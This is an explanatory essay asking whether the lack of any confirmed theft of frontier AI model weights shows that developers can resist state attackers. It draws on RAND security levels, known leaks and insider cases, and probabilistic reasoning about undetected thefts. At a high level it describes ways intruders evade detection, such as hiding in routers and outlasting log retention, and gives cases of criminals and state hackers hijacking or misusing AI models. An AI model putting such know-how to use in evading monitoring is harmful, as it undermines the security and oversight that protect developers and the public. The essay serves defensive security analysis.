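# Does the absence of any publicly known theft of frontier AI model weights show that developers can resist states?

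## What is publicly known about theft of frontier model weights?

Model weight theft is the unauthorised copying of a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model's weights, the numbers set during training. Frontier developers, the small group of companies that train models at or near the most capable level, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They spend hundreds of millions of dollars producing the weights of their most capable models, and they keep those weights private. No one has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen weights from any of these companies. This could mean that the developers can keep states out, that no state has made a serious attempt, or that a theft has happened and the public does not know.

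### Why a copy of the weights is enough

A model's weights are billions of numerical parameters, adjusted during training, that encode what the model has learned. People use a closed model such as Anthropic's Claude by sending requests to the company's servers, so they never receive the weights, and the company can refuse a request or ban an account. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights. Anyone can then run the model on their own hardware and remove its safety constraints, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains.

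A thief with a closed model's weights would have the same freedom and, on average, a more capable model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, adds that the thief would escape the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that give legitimate companies reason to be careful.

Running a model also costs far less than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that the computing needed to run a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). At that price, the $78 million reported for GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens. Besides the weights and computing power, a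 thief needs only the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into), and may be able to infer that from the weights.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, compares weights with the techniques and know-how behind a model. Someone who stole a training recipe would still need chips, data and engineers to use it, whereas someone with the weights can run and adapt the model at once, without doing any research. Know-how can still be worth more in the long run, because it improves every later model the thief trains. One example in the study is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's judgements to make a model more helpful. Someone who stole it before publication would not have gained a working model, but would have had an advantage in each model they later built.

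Copying weights also leaves the original in place. The developer loses exclusive possession but keeps the file, and its service runs on as before.

### What resisting a state means

Whether a system is secure depends on who is attacking it. RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money available for a single operation. It also described a security level (SL) to match each class.

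| Level | Attackers that it should stop | Size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million |
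| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest cyber powers | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Insiders are classed at SL3 even though they have far less money than a crime syndicate, because they already have access. The 1,000 people in the top class have skills years ahead of the public state of the art, and they can use infrastructure and access that a state has built over decades.

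Resisting states requires defences at SL4 or SL5. The leading cyber powers can run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop, but only a handful of the kind SL5 is meant to stop. SL4 is therefore enough only for a target that no leading power ranks among its few top priorities. RAND also defines the higher levels more cautiously. It says an SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, but for SL5 it requires only that one could plausibly claim the system would stop most of them.

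A company could block every route a criminal gang might take to its model's weights and still be vulnerable to states. RAND lists 38 ways to reach a model's weights, from unpatched software to bribery, wiretaps and armed break-ins. Its experts judged eight of them infeasible for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for one or both of the state classes. To counter stronger attackers, RAND's benchmarks increase the number of independent security layers from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. SL5 also requires the weights to be kept on a completely isolated network, except where the company needs them to serve customers.

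That exception is a hard problem because a developer that sells access to a model has to keep it online. RAND wrote in 2024 that standard industry methods could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, and that SL5 was not yet possible. But its experts disagreed sharply about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The scale is a rough guide based on expert opinion, and nobody has tested it against actual weight thefts.

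### The wording of the public record

Bengio and colleagues wrote that as of December 2025 there were "no confirmed, publicly documented instances of model weight theft". The statement covers theft by anyone, not only by states. It would still be true if a developer suspected a theft but could not prove it, or had proved one and kept it secret. The same passage does, however, mention other reported breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems.

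On 1 October 2026 the news agency Reuters wrote of "few known cases", which suggests that there have been some. This is compatible with no confirmed theft by a state if those cases are leaks. Bengio and colleagues treat leakage and theft as separate ways for closed weights to get out. In 2024 RAND knew of one leading model whose weights had leaked irretrievably, and thought that a second could "arguably" be added. News coverage later in October 2026 reported a criminal case against an OpenAI engineer but no confirmed theft of weights.

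### Leaks, insiders, borrowed access and imitation

The leaks RAND had in mind involved Meta and the French company Mistral. Meta had shared the weights of its LLaMA model with outside researchers, and in March 2023 they appeared online for anyone to download. In January 2024 the same thing happened to a Mistral model that circulated under the name "Miqu", and Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak. In both cases the weights came out through people who already had access to them. The leaks show that the weights of leading models have escaped, but they don't change the record on theft by states, because no state had to break through a developer's defences to get the files. The public also learned of these leaks because the files were on the open internet, where a spy would not put them.

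Insiders have taken valuable material other than weights. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets. Thiergart (2025) described the case without naming him in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, and said an engineer had taken more than 500 documents on chip design. A recipient would have needed factories and engineers to use these blueprints. The case does not count as weight theft, but it is evidence about defences, because a single employee, an attacker of the SL3 class, got the documents out of a company with a reputation as one of the industry's leaders in security.

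The OpenAI case is of the same type. The Justice Department announced on 13 October 2026 that federal agents had arrested an engineer at the company and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. OpenAI found the device. The engineer had been in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. The charge is unproven and concerns conversations rather than weights.

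People also call a model "stolen" when someone has merely used it without permission. The security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and it received more than 127,000 outside requests, many of them probes for open models or attempts to use stolen access keys. One group sent the decoy its full instructions for an automated hacking campaign. Symantec's researchers wrote that "the stolen model" plans and drives the attack in this scheme, as Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reported. The hackers in such a scheme run the model on its owner's machines, at the owner's expense, without copying it. They lose access as soon as the owner closes the gap, which would not stop someone who held the weights. The outsiders who gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model,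 in 2026 likewise gained use of the model rather than a copy of its weights.

Distillation is harder to classify. It means training one model on the outputs of another, so that the new model picks up some of the old one's abilities. RAND lists it among its 38 routes, and its study covers the "mimicry" of weights as well as their theft, so a strict reader of RAND might count a successful distillation campaign as a breach. But the new model has different weights, and the imitator gets the outputs through the same service that paying customers use. The distillation campaigns of 2026 are therefore little evidence of whether a state could reach the files behind that service, and they do not count as known thefts of weights.

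### What developers promise and what outsiders estimate

Developers' public security commitments provide some evidence about their defences that does not depend on the record of thefts. Bengio and colleagues found that these commitments vary widely. Some developers commit to securing their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3 and does not cover states. Others have made no public commitment on security.

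An early version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling more dangerous models, required security good enough that "non-state attackers are unlikely to be able to steal model weights", as quoted in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024). Because this standard covered only non-state attackers, a company could meet it and still lose its weights to a foreign intelligence service.

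OpenAI has made a broader statement. A spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said that the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states. A company can spend heavily on protection against states without being able to stop them. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told The Indian Express that, since before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, employees had warned that lax controls could let outsiders, including foreign governments, obtain sensitive information about the company's technology with relative ease. Anyone with access to the code could see the technical details of many projects. These warnings concerned know-how, and the weights may have been better protected. OpenAI has also started to change its approach. According to one of the newspaper's sources, a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on security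 infrastructure in August 2026.

In a talk dated 30 May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards a solid SL3. A few of the most advanced might have begun on some SL4 measures, while others were much further behind. She said that this was her own estimate and that no laboratory publishes its level. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project to prepare the industry for the top level, so she talks regularly with the people who run security at these companies. She also has a cause to promote, and her estimate is now well over a year old. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, also puts most laboratories at SL2 or SL3 and estimates that SL5 could take five years of research and development. These two informal estimates are weaker evidence than an independent audit would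 be, but both put most developers below the level at which resistance to states begins.

The task force's own work supports the same conclusion for SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March, is a first draft of requirements intended to let frontier laboratories reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and switch it on within six months of deciding to do so. An industry that already had this level of security would have little reason to plan for reaching it in two or three years. The draft would cut the laboratory's working network off from the outside world and keep the weights in enclosures with a physical limit on how much data can leave, so that a thief who got past every other defence still could not carry out a large file. OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief are listed as contributors, with the caveat that being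 listed does not imply agreement with everything in the document.

Part of the delay is outside the developers' control. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on a separate processor to shield the model's memory, and that commercial chip makers do not design against physical attack. New hardware protections take years to develop. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks protecting weights from top-tier adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers also lack governments' classified intelligence about threats. The draft standard leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without a government's help.

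## When is the absence of a known theft evidence of security?

The absence of a known theft is evidence of security only to the extent that a theft would probably have become known. If the public would almost certainly hear of a theft by a state, the lack of any publicly confirmed theft would count strongly in developers' favour. But if most thefts would stay secret, the public record would look much the same whether defences were strong or weak.

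### Four histories with the same record

At least four histories lead to a clean record:

- No state made a serious attempt.
- A state tried and failed.
- A state copied the weights, and the developer did not notice.
- A state copied the weights, and the developer or its government noticed but kept quiet.

If no theft is publicly known, states may not have tried to steal the weights, which would leave the defences untested, or a state may have tried and failed, or succeeded in secret. Only a failed attempt would show resistance, and even that could be luck, because attacks on badly defended companies sometimes fail too. An outsider can't tell from the public record which of these happened, but can ask how probable it is that no theft would be known if the defences were strong, and compare that with the probability if they were weak.

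The likelihood ratio is the probability of there being no known theft if developers can resist states, divided by the probability of there being none if they can't. Multiplying the prior odds that developers can resist states by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 means the absence of a known theft is not evidence either way.

Four probabilities determine the ratio. Let *a* be the chance that a state made a serious attempt, *s* the chance that an attempt succeeds against weak defences, *r* the chance that it succeeds against resistant ones, and *d* the chance that a successful theft has become public by now.

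| What happened | Probability if defences are weak | Probability if defences are resistant |
|---|---|---|
| No serious attempt | 1 − *a* | 1 − *a* |
| Attempt failed | *a*(1 − *s*) | *a*(1 − *r*) |
| Theft succeeded, public does not know | *as*(1 − *d*) | *ar*(1 − *d*) |
| Theft succeeded, public knows | *asd* | *ard* |

Unnoticed thefts and thefts that someone kept quiet share a row because they look the same to the public. Every row except the last produces a clean record, so the probability of a clean record is 1 − *asd* with weak defences and 1 − *ard* with resistant ones. The likelihood ratio is therefore:

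(1 − *ard*) / (1 − *asd*)

For a single possible theft, the absence of a known theft is at most 1/(1 − *d*) times as likely if developers can resist states as it is if they can't, where *d* is the chance that a theft would be public by now. The first probability can't exceed 1, and the second can't fall below 1 − *d*, its value when a state certainly tried and weak defences certainly failed. This limit holds whatever one believes about states' efforts or developers' defences. If *d* is 0.2, the limit is 1.25, and a person who started with a 20% belief that developers can resist could not go above 24%. Going from 20% to 50% requires a ratio of 4, and so a *d* of at least 0.75.

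### Two worked cases

The two sets of inputs below both start from a 20% chance that developers can resist states. All the numbers are illustrative, but the 20% fits the informal estimates that put most developers below SL4. Bengio and colleagues also cite research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

| | Most thefts stay secret | Most thefts become public |
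|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious attempt (*a*) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Success against weak defences (*s*) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Success against resistant defences (*r*) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Chance that a theft is public by now (*d*) | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.08 | 3.54 |
| **Chance of resistance, given a clean record** | **21%** | **47%** |
| Chance that no state tried | 53% | 24% |
| Chance that a state tried and failed | 19% | 59% |
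| Chance that a state succeeded in secret | 28% | 16% |

In the first case, a clean record has a probability of 1 − 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.995 with resistant defences and 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.92 with weak ones. The ratio is 1.08. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 by this ratio gives new odds of 0.27, so the clean record raises the probability of resistant defences from 20% to about 21%. With these inputs, a secret theft is also more likely than a failed attempt.

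In the second case, a clean record has a probability of about 0.96 with resistant defences and only 0.27 with weak ones, so it is a good test of the defences. The gain depends on attempts and exposure together. In the first case, raising *a* and *s* to 0.9 while leaving *d* at 0.2 gives 23%, and raising only *d* to 0.9 gives 28%.

Direct knowledge of a failed attempt would be much stronger evidence. In the first case, such a failure is 0.95/0.2 = 4.75 times as probable with resistant defences as with weak ones, so learning of one would raise the probability that defences are resistant from 20% to 54%.

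The formula assumes, for simplicity, that *d* is the same for strong and weak developers. A company that can't keep a state out is probably also worse at noticing an intrusion, so thefts from it are less likely to become public. The ceiling on the ratio depends on *d* for weak developers, because thefts from them are the ones that would end the clean record. Suppose that in the second case *d* stays at 0.9 for a resistant developer but falls to 0.2 for a weak one. The clean record then raises the probability of resistance from 20% to only 22%, instead of to 47%.

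### What philosophers say about absent evidence

People often dismiss arguments from silence with the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, used it when no weapons of mass destruction turned up in Iraq after the 2003 invasion. The philosopher Elliott Sober examined the slogan using the likelihood ratio's comparison of how probable an observation is under rival hypotheses.

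One of his examples is the search for fossils. If finding a fossil intermediate between two living species would make it more likely that they share an ancestor, then failing to find one must make it less likely, however slightly. The slogan is therefore wrong if taken literally. But the fossil record is so patchy that a search may well fail even if the intermediate animals existed, so the failure is very weak evidence against a shared ancestor.

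Weight theft has the same imbalance. With the inputs from the first worked case, a confirmed theft would be 16 times as probable with weak defences as with resistant ones, and would cut the probability that developers can resist states from 20% to under 2%. The lack of a confirmed theft raises it by one percentage point. The slogan is a fair warning only when *d* is low. In Iraq, searchers had free access to the country, so finding nothing was stronger evidence than the slogan suggests.

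A reply to Sober defends a narrower version of the slogan. It distinguishes having a reason to believe something from having objective evidence for it, which requires probabilities with an objective basis. By that standard, the absence of known thefts is not objective evidence of security, because nobody has measured *d* for weight thefts. Two careful people can assign *d* different values and draw different conclusions from the same record.

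Philosophers use the term "epistemic coverage" for the condition that makes it safe to reason "if that were true, I would have heard". Roughly, one's sources must be likely both to notice the fact and to pass it on. In an old dispute in geology, a geologist named Bell argued that a region had never lain under the sea, because a submergence would have left plenty of traces and people had found very few. He then argued against the possibility that glaciers had removed them. Inferring security from the absence of known thefts likewise requires showing that a theft would leave traces and that nobody has hidden or erased them.

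Sober also points out that people should reason from the fullest description of what they have observed. Failing to find an intermediate fossil is a different observation from finding other fossils in its place, and the two need not support the same conclusion. For frontier developers, the full observation is that no weight theft has been confirmed but several other failures are known. For example, hackers infiltrated Microsoft's email systems, and an engineer took chip designs from Google. Such breaches are more likely at companies with weak defences, so they could easily cancel a likelihood ratio of 1.08.

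### The argument from many thefts

The calculation so far covers only one possible theft. The best argument for taking the lack of known thefts seriously is that, if defences were weak, states might have stolen weights many times, and some of those thefts would probably have become public. Several companies have had weights worth stealing for several years, and RAND thought each leading cyber power could run more than 100 substantial operations a year.

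If each theft has a probability *d* of becoming public, the chance that at least one of *n* independent thefts does is 1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*. At *d* = 0.2, that chance is 20% for one theft, 67% for five and 89% for ten. The absence of a publicly known theft is therefore 9.3 times as probable if there were no thefts as if there were ten. If weak defences would certainly have led to ten thefts and resistant defences to none, that absence would raise a prior 20% probability of resistance to 70%, even though four in five thefts stay secret.

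This is a good argument against widespread theft by many careless thieves. It is much weaker against one careful theft, where the ratio is still 1.25 or below. Even one theft may be enough to matter to someone worried about who holds a particular model.

The 89% also depends on the thefts being independent, meaning that whether one stays secret doesn't affect whether the next does. *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (2014) reports that analysts frequently assume intrusions follow a Poisson process, a model in which events occur independently at a steady average rate. There are at least two reasons to doubt that thefts of weights are independent.

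The same intelligence service may have carried out all the thefts. If it can hide one, it can probably hide the next by the same methods. Suppose there is an even chance that the thief is skilled enough to keep every theft secret or that each of its thefts has a 40% chance of becoming public. The average chance of exposure per theft is still 20%. But the chance that at least one of ten thefts becomes public drops from 89% to 50%, and the clean record raises the chance of resistance to 33% rather than 70%. More thefts would barely change these figures, because there would still be an even chance that the thief is never exposed. A service might also break into a company once and copy each new model as it appears, in which case ten thefts would involve only one break-in to discover.

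Developers may also share weaknesses in detection. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. It reports that some espionage groups hide in routers and virtual private network (VPN) devices, which usually lack the monitoring software that companies install on ordinary computers. One malicious program, BRICKSTORM, gave intruders access for nearly 400 days. Companies commonly keep activity logs for only 90 days, so by the time anyone investigates, the logs that would show how the intruder got in are gone. If several developers used similar devices and deleted their logs on the same schedule, they could all miss the same intruder.

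When companies share a blind spot, one discovery may expose several thefts at once, because a company that finds the intruder's tools can tell others what to look for. Known thefts would then come in clusters, with long gaps between them. A period with no known theft would therefore be weaker evidence of security than if each theft had its own separate chance of exposure.

### How many thefts twenty clean years can rule out

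Medicine has a standard method for judging risk when nothing has gone wrong yet. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) warns surgeons against concluding that an operation is safe because they have performed it some number of times without a particular complication. It recommends the "rule of three", from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. If none of *n* patients has had the complication, one can be 95% confident that its probability is at most 3/*n*. After 100 operations without the complication, the risk could still be as high as 3%.

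The rule is an approximation for *n* above 30. Frontier developers have a shorter history, so their case requires the exact calculation. Five companies over four years, for example, give twenty developer-years. If *p* is the chance that a state steals a given company's weights in a given year, and every theft becomes public at once, the chance of no known theft in that time is (1 − *p*)^20. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 14%. The upper limit is therefore 14% a year, because a higher rate would have produced a known theft more than 95% of the time.

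If only one theft in five becomes public, the chance of a publicly known theft in a given year is 0.2 × *p*. Twenty years without a known theft still limit that product to about 14%, which limits *p* itself to about 70% a year. If fewer than about one in seven thefts became public, *p* would have no upper limit, and twenty years without a known theft would be compatible with a state stealing from every developer every year.

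Even the 14% limit applies only to the rate of theft, from which we can infer little about resistance. The rate would be 10% a year if states made a serious attempt in one year out of ten and always succeeded, or if they attacked every year and failed nine times out of ten. The method also assumes that years are independent, so a careful thief or a shared blind spot weakens it as well as the argument from many thefts.

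Statisticians disagree about how to use such limits. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three as pessimistic and notes that the pessimism compounds when people combine several probabilities. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a cautious upper bound can backfire when used in a further calculation or a decision. It recommends being candid rather than conservative, by stating a prior that uses all available information and reporting the full range of uncertainty that results.

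The 70% figure is the highest annual rate of theft that the record fails to rule out, not a best guess. If someone starts by treating every annual rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then after twenty years without a known theft their average estimate would be about 4.5% if every theft becomes known and about 22% if one in five does. But that starting assumption is a poor summary of what people know about states and developers, and a different one would give different averages. The two worked cases are more transparent because they state their inputs, which readers can replace.

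### Why recent years count for less

Some thefts that will eventually become public are not public yet. Insurers face the same problem with ordinary hacking and call these cases "incurred but not reported". *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents* (2024), a study of how to estimate the number of such cases, notes that companies may discover a breach days, months or years after it happened.

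Even after a victim discovers a theft, the public may not learn of it for some time. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) gives the example of Uber, which lost the data of 57 million people in October 2016 in a breach that became public in November 2017. It also examines 698 breaches of US businesses from 2011 and 2012 and finds no apparent relationship between the size of a breach and the delay before it entered a public database. The theft of a frontier model may likewise not become public any faster than a minor theft, even though it is more serious.

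Sangari and Dallal (2022), in *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents*, showed how delays distort incident counts. They merged several databases of cyber incidents and matched the victims to a list of about 55 million US businesses. The raw counts fell in the most recent period, as if attacks were becoming rarer. To correct for delay, they estimated the share of incidents that become known within a given time and divided the reported count by that share. For example, if a quarter of a month's incidents have been reported so far, the true count is about four times the reported one. After this correction, the recent decline became an increase.

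Their method cannot correct a count of zero, since zero divided by any share is still zero. But the delay does reduce the amount of history that counts as evidence. In the earlier example of five developers over four years, we can assume that every theft eventually becomes public, and that 70% of thefts from the earliest year would be known by now, then 50%, 30% and 10% for the later years. The twenty developer-years then carry about as much information as eight fully visible ones, and the upper limit on thefts rises from 14% to about 34% a year. These percentages are again illustrative, but any delay raises the limit.

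The delay before a theft becomes public is hard to measure because researchers can time only the cases that have come out. If half of all thefts became public within a year and the other half after ten years, a researcher checking three years after the thefts would see only the quick ones and conclude that thefts come out within a year. Epidemiologists call this right truncation. *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* describes how it affects estimates of the time from infection to symptoms, since during an outbreak analysts can observe only what happens before a cut-off date. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* reports that researchers have rarely handled this and related biases correctly, and that the resulting errors are large.

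Sangari and Dallal tried to remove the bias by using older incidents to estimate the longer delays. They found two groups of cases, which they interpreted as incidents discovered right away and incidents that take much longer to discover and disclose. Only 8 to 18% were in the first group. Some reports took five to ten years. Marriott's major breach began in 2014 and became public in 2018. A theft of weights in 2023 with the same delay would become public in 2027. Even the corrected method can't estimate delays longer than the period the data covers without making assumptions about them, and valuable frontier weights have existed for only a short time.

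The delays also change over time, so old cases are an imperfect guide to new ones. In Sangari and Dallal's data, the average delay in the quick group rose from under 60 days before 2016 to around 140 days in early 2018. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023), a comparison across US states, also found that delays may not be constant, and that analysts who ignore the changes can underestimate the number of unreported breaches.

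### Which thefts become known

Some thefts never become public, and those that do are not a random sample. Sober discusses an example that goes back to the physicist Arthur Eddington, in which someone pulls a net from a lake and finds only large fish. If small fish can slip through the holes, the net would contain only large fish whether or not the lake had small ones, so the catch is no evidence about the small ones.

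Statistics on known intrusions have the same weakness. In Kutscher's figures for 2025, the median dwell time, the time between an intruder's entry and discovery, was 14 days for all cases and 122 days for espionage. Both numbers cover only discovered intrusions that Mandiant investigated. They leave out intruders nobody has found, so the true median for espionage is probably longer. Larger samples do not solve the problem. The 2014 study of the Poisson assumption covered more than 260,000 computer systems over almost three years, but it too could analyse only detected intrusions.

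When criminals steal customers' data, the theft can become public within weeks, as a recent breach at an AI company shows. Fireworks, which provides infrastructure for running AI models, discovered a break-in on 6 October 2026. Later that month, attackers reached its development machines through an outside cloud provider. Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that the company had published details of both incidents by 10 November. Investigators had attributed the first to a well-known criminal group that was after money. Because the thieves had taken customers' data, Fireworks notified the customers, and one of them, the software company Notion, published its own notice.

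Fireworks is not a frontier developer, and nothing in the report suggests that a state was involved, so the speed of the disclosure is a poor guide to how quickly a state's theft of weights would become public. Weights need not contain customer records, so a developer that lost only its weights might have no customer to notify.

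## Have states had reason to try?

If no state has made a serious attempt to copy a frontier model's weights, the absence of publicly known thefts is no evidence about developers' defences. The chance that a state has made such an attempt, *a* in the likelihood-ratio formula, depends on what it would gain from the weights and whether it could get much the same thing more easily. A serious attempt here means an operation by a state's hackers or agents to copy weights, with roughly the people and money of RAND's SL4 class. A few deceptive emails to a developer's staff don't count, and neither does distillation, which doesn't involve access to the weights.

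### What a copy would give a state

Yusuf Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute think tank, argued in written testimony to a US House committee that Chinese hackers could cheaply adapt a stolen model for military uses, surveillance or cyberattacks (*China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, 2026).

States can already do some of this through accounts under false names, but the developer can then monitor what they do. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations it had shut down, Anthropic described a hacking group whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage. The group used Claude to build malware, run phishing campaigns and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Because this activity went through Anthropic's servers, the company could identify more than 20 of the group's targets and one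 operator's alias. If the group had run its own copy of the model, Anthropic would have had no record of the activity.

Dave Banerjee's blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, which he describes as hastily written, lists mass surveillance and weapons development among the uses of a stolen model without its safeguards.

He sees more value in stealing a model that the public cannot use yet. His example is a future OpenAI model, used only inside the company, that makes its AI research five times faster. A country that was behind could steal the model, speed up its own research by the same factor and perhaps pull ahead. He thinks an unreleased model that gave no such boost might be less worth stealing.

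A state could also use an unreleased model for cyberattacks. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the general public in April 2026. At the hearing where Mahmood testified, Representative André Carson said that hackers would use the model to find flaws in the systems behind finance and critical infrastructure (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing*, 2026). An intelligence service would want the model for the same purpose.

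The weights are less useful for studying a rival's methods. Banerjee thinks they reveal little beyond the model's architecture, unless the developer trained the model on internal documents that a thief could extract from it. A state that mainly wanted methods would do better to target documents and staff.

Banerjee also doubts that a thief could make much money. Another government might pay $100 million or more for a frontier model, but he assumes that only countries in the AI race would be interested, and they would gain little if free models were only a couple of months behind. Selling access to the public also looks unprofitable. A state such as Russia lacks the computing infrastructure to match OpenAI's prices, and if it offered a model that OpenAI had not released, he expects that OpenAI would release the original and outcompete it. These are good reasons to discount profit as a motive,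 but they apply less to espionage or military use, where the state does not need to sell anything.

### Reasons to wait or do without

Stolen weights stay the same while the developer keeps releasing better models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reports that when Anthropic released a new model during a distillation campaign against Claude by the Chinese company MiniMax, MiniMax switched to the new model within 24 hours. A thief who wanted the new weights would have to steal them too. Mahmood puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones, so a stolen model might stop being better than China's own in well under a year.

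Running the model also takes scarce chips. Mahmood cites an estimate that all Chinese organisations combined own about a fifth as much AI computing power as Google. A company serving a stolen model to millions of people would have to take chips away from other work. An intelligence service would need far fewer. At RAND's 2024 estimate of running costs, a billion tokens a day would cost under $5,000. The largest models of 2026 may cost more to run, but the chip shortage would still hinder a company selling access to the model much more than an intelligence service using it in secret.

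Open-weight models are free, and a state can use them as privately and freely as a stolen model. They are only a few months behind the latest models. That lag may not matter for translating intercepted messages, but a state that wants to find software flaws nobody else can find might need the latest model.

Exposure could also harm a state. Banerjee says a developer could easily recognise its own model if a thief published it or sold access to it, for instance by having trained it to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase. He expects that public knowledge that a state had stolen an American frontier model would damage that state's diplomatic relations. He also expects developers would respond by tightening security, so a state might get only one chance, though he is unsure of this and would not be surprised if attackers got many.

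The diplomatic consequences of stealing weights are hard to judge from what has happened so far. In April 2026 the White House accused mostly China-based actors of copying American models through distillation, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. By the end of September the American and Chinese governments had nevertheless agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Stealing weights would be a more serious accusation than distillation, and a government with talks under way has more to lose from being accused.

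### Access held in reserve

A state can also recruit an employee or plant malware at a developer, then wait to copy the weights until a new model gives its rival a lead that matters. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described a similar possibility in a podcast interview. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, relaying a South China Morning Post report, quoted him as saying that China could step in at any moment, steal the American companies' progress and catch up. On this view, the United States gains little by pulling further ahead.

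China may know of many software flaws it could use to break into developers' systems. According to Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, told the April hearing that China requires its researchers to report software flaws to the government before publishing them.

Whether waiting makes sense depends on how likely copying is to expose the intruder. Suppose today's model is worth 1 to the state, the next important model is worth *V*, and copying today's model has a probability *b* of ending the state's access. A state that copies today's model and then tries to copy the next can expect 1 + (1 − *b*)*V*, while one that waits for the next can expect *V*. Waiting is better only if *bV* is greater than 1. If the next model is worth three times as much as today's, *b* has to be above one in three. If *b* is only 10%, the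 next model has to be worth more than ten times as much. The state might also lose its access while it waits, because the employee leaves or the company repairs the flaw, which favours copying early.

An intelligence service that expects to go unnoticed therefore has little reason to hold back. Weak detection makes an attempt more likely and also makes the public less likely to hear of a success. "No serious attempt" also covers a state that is already inside a developer's systems but is keeping its access for later use and has not yet copied anything, even though the developer has failed to keep it out.

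### The cheaper route

Most of what is publicly known about Chinese efforts to acquire American models concerns distillation. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have used millions of requests to extract billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies also call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and say it has made their work significantly faster and cheaper.

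The companies get around American restrictions through "transfer stations", grey-market intermediaries that hide where a request comes from. They buy premium subscriptions in bulk, share them among teams of developers, and switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by the middle of 2026.

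The advisory comes from the NSA, CISA and FBI, which have access to classified intelligence, but some of its details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. They also judge that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than that the government ordered them.

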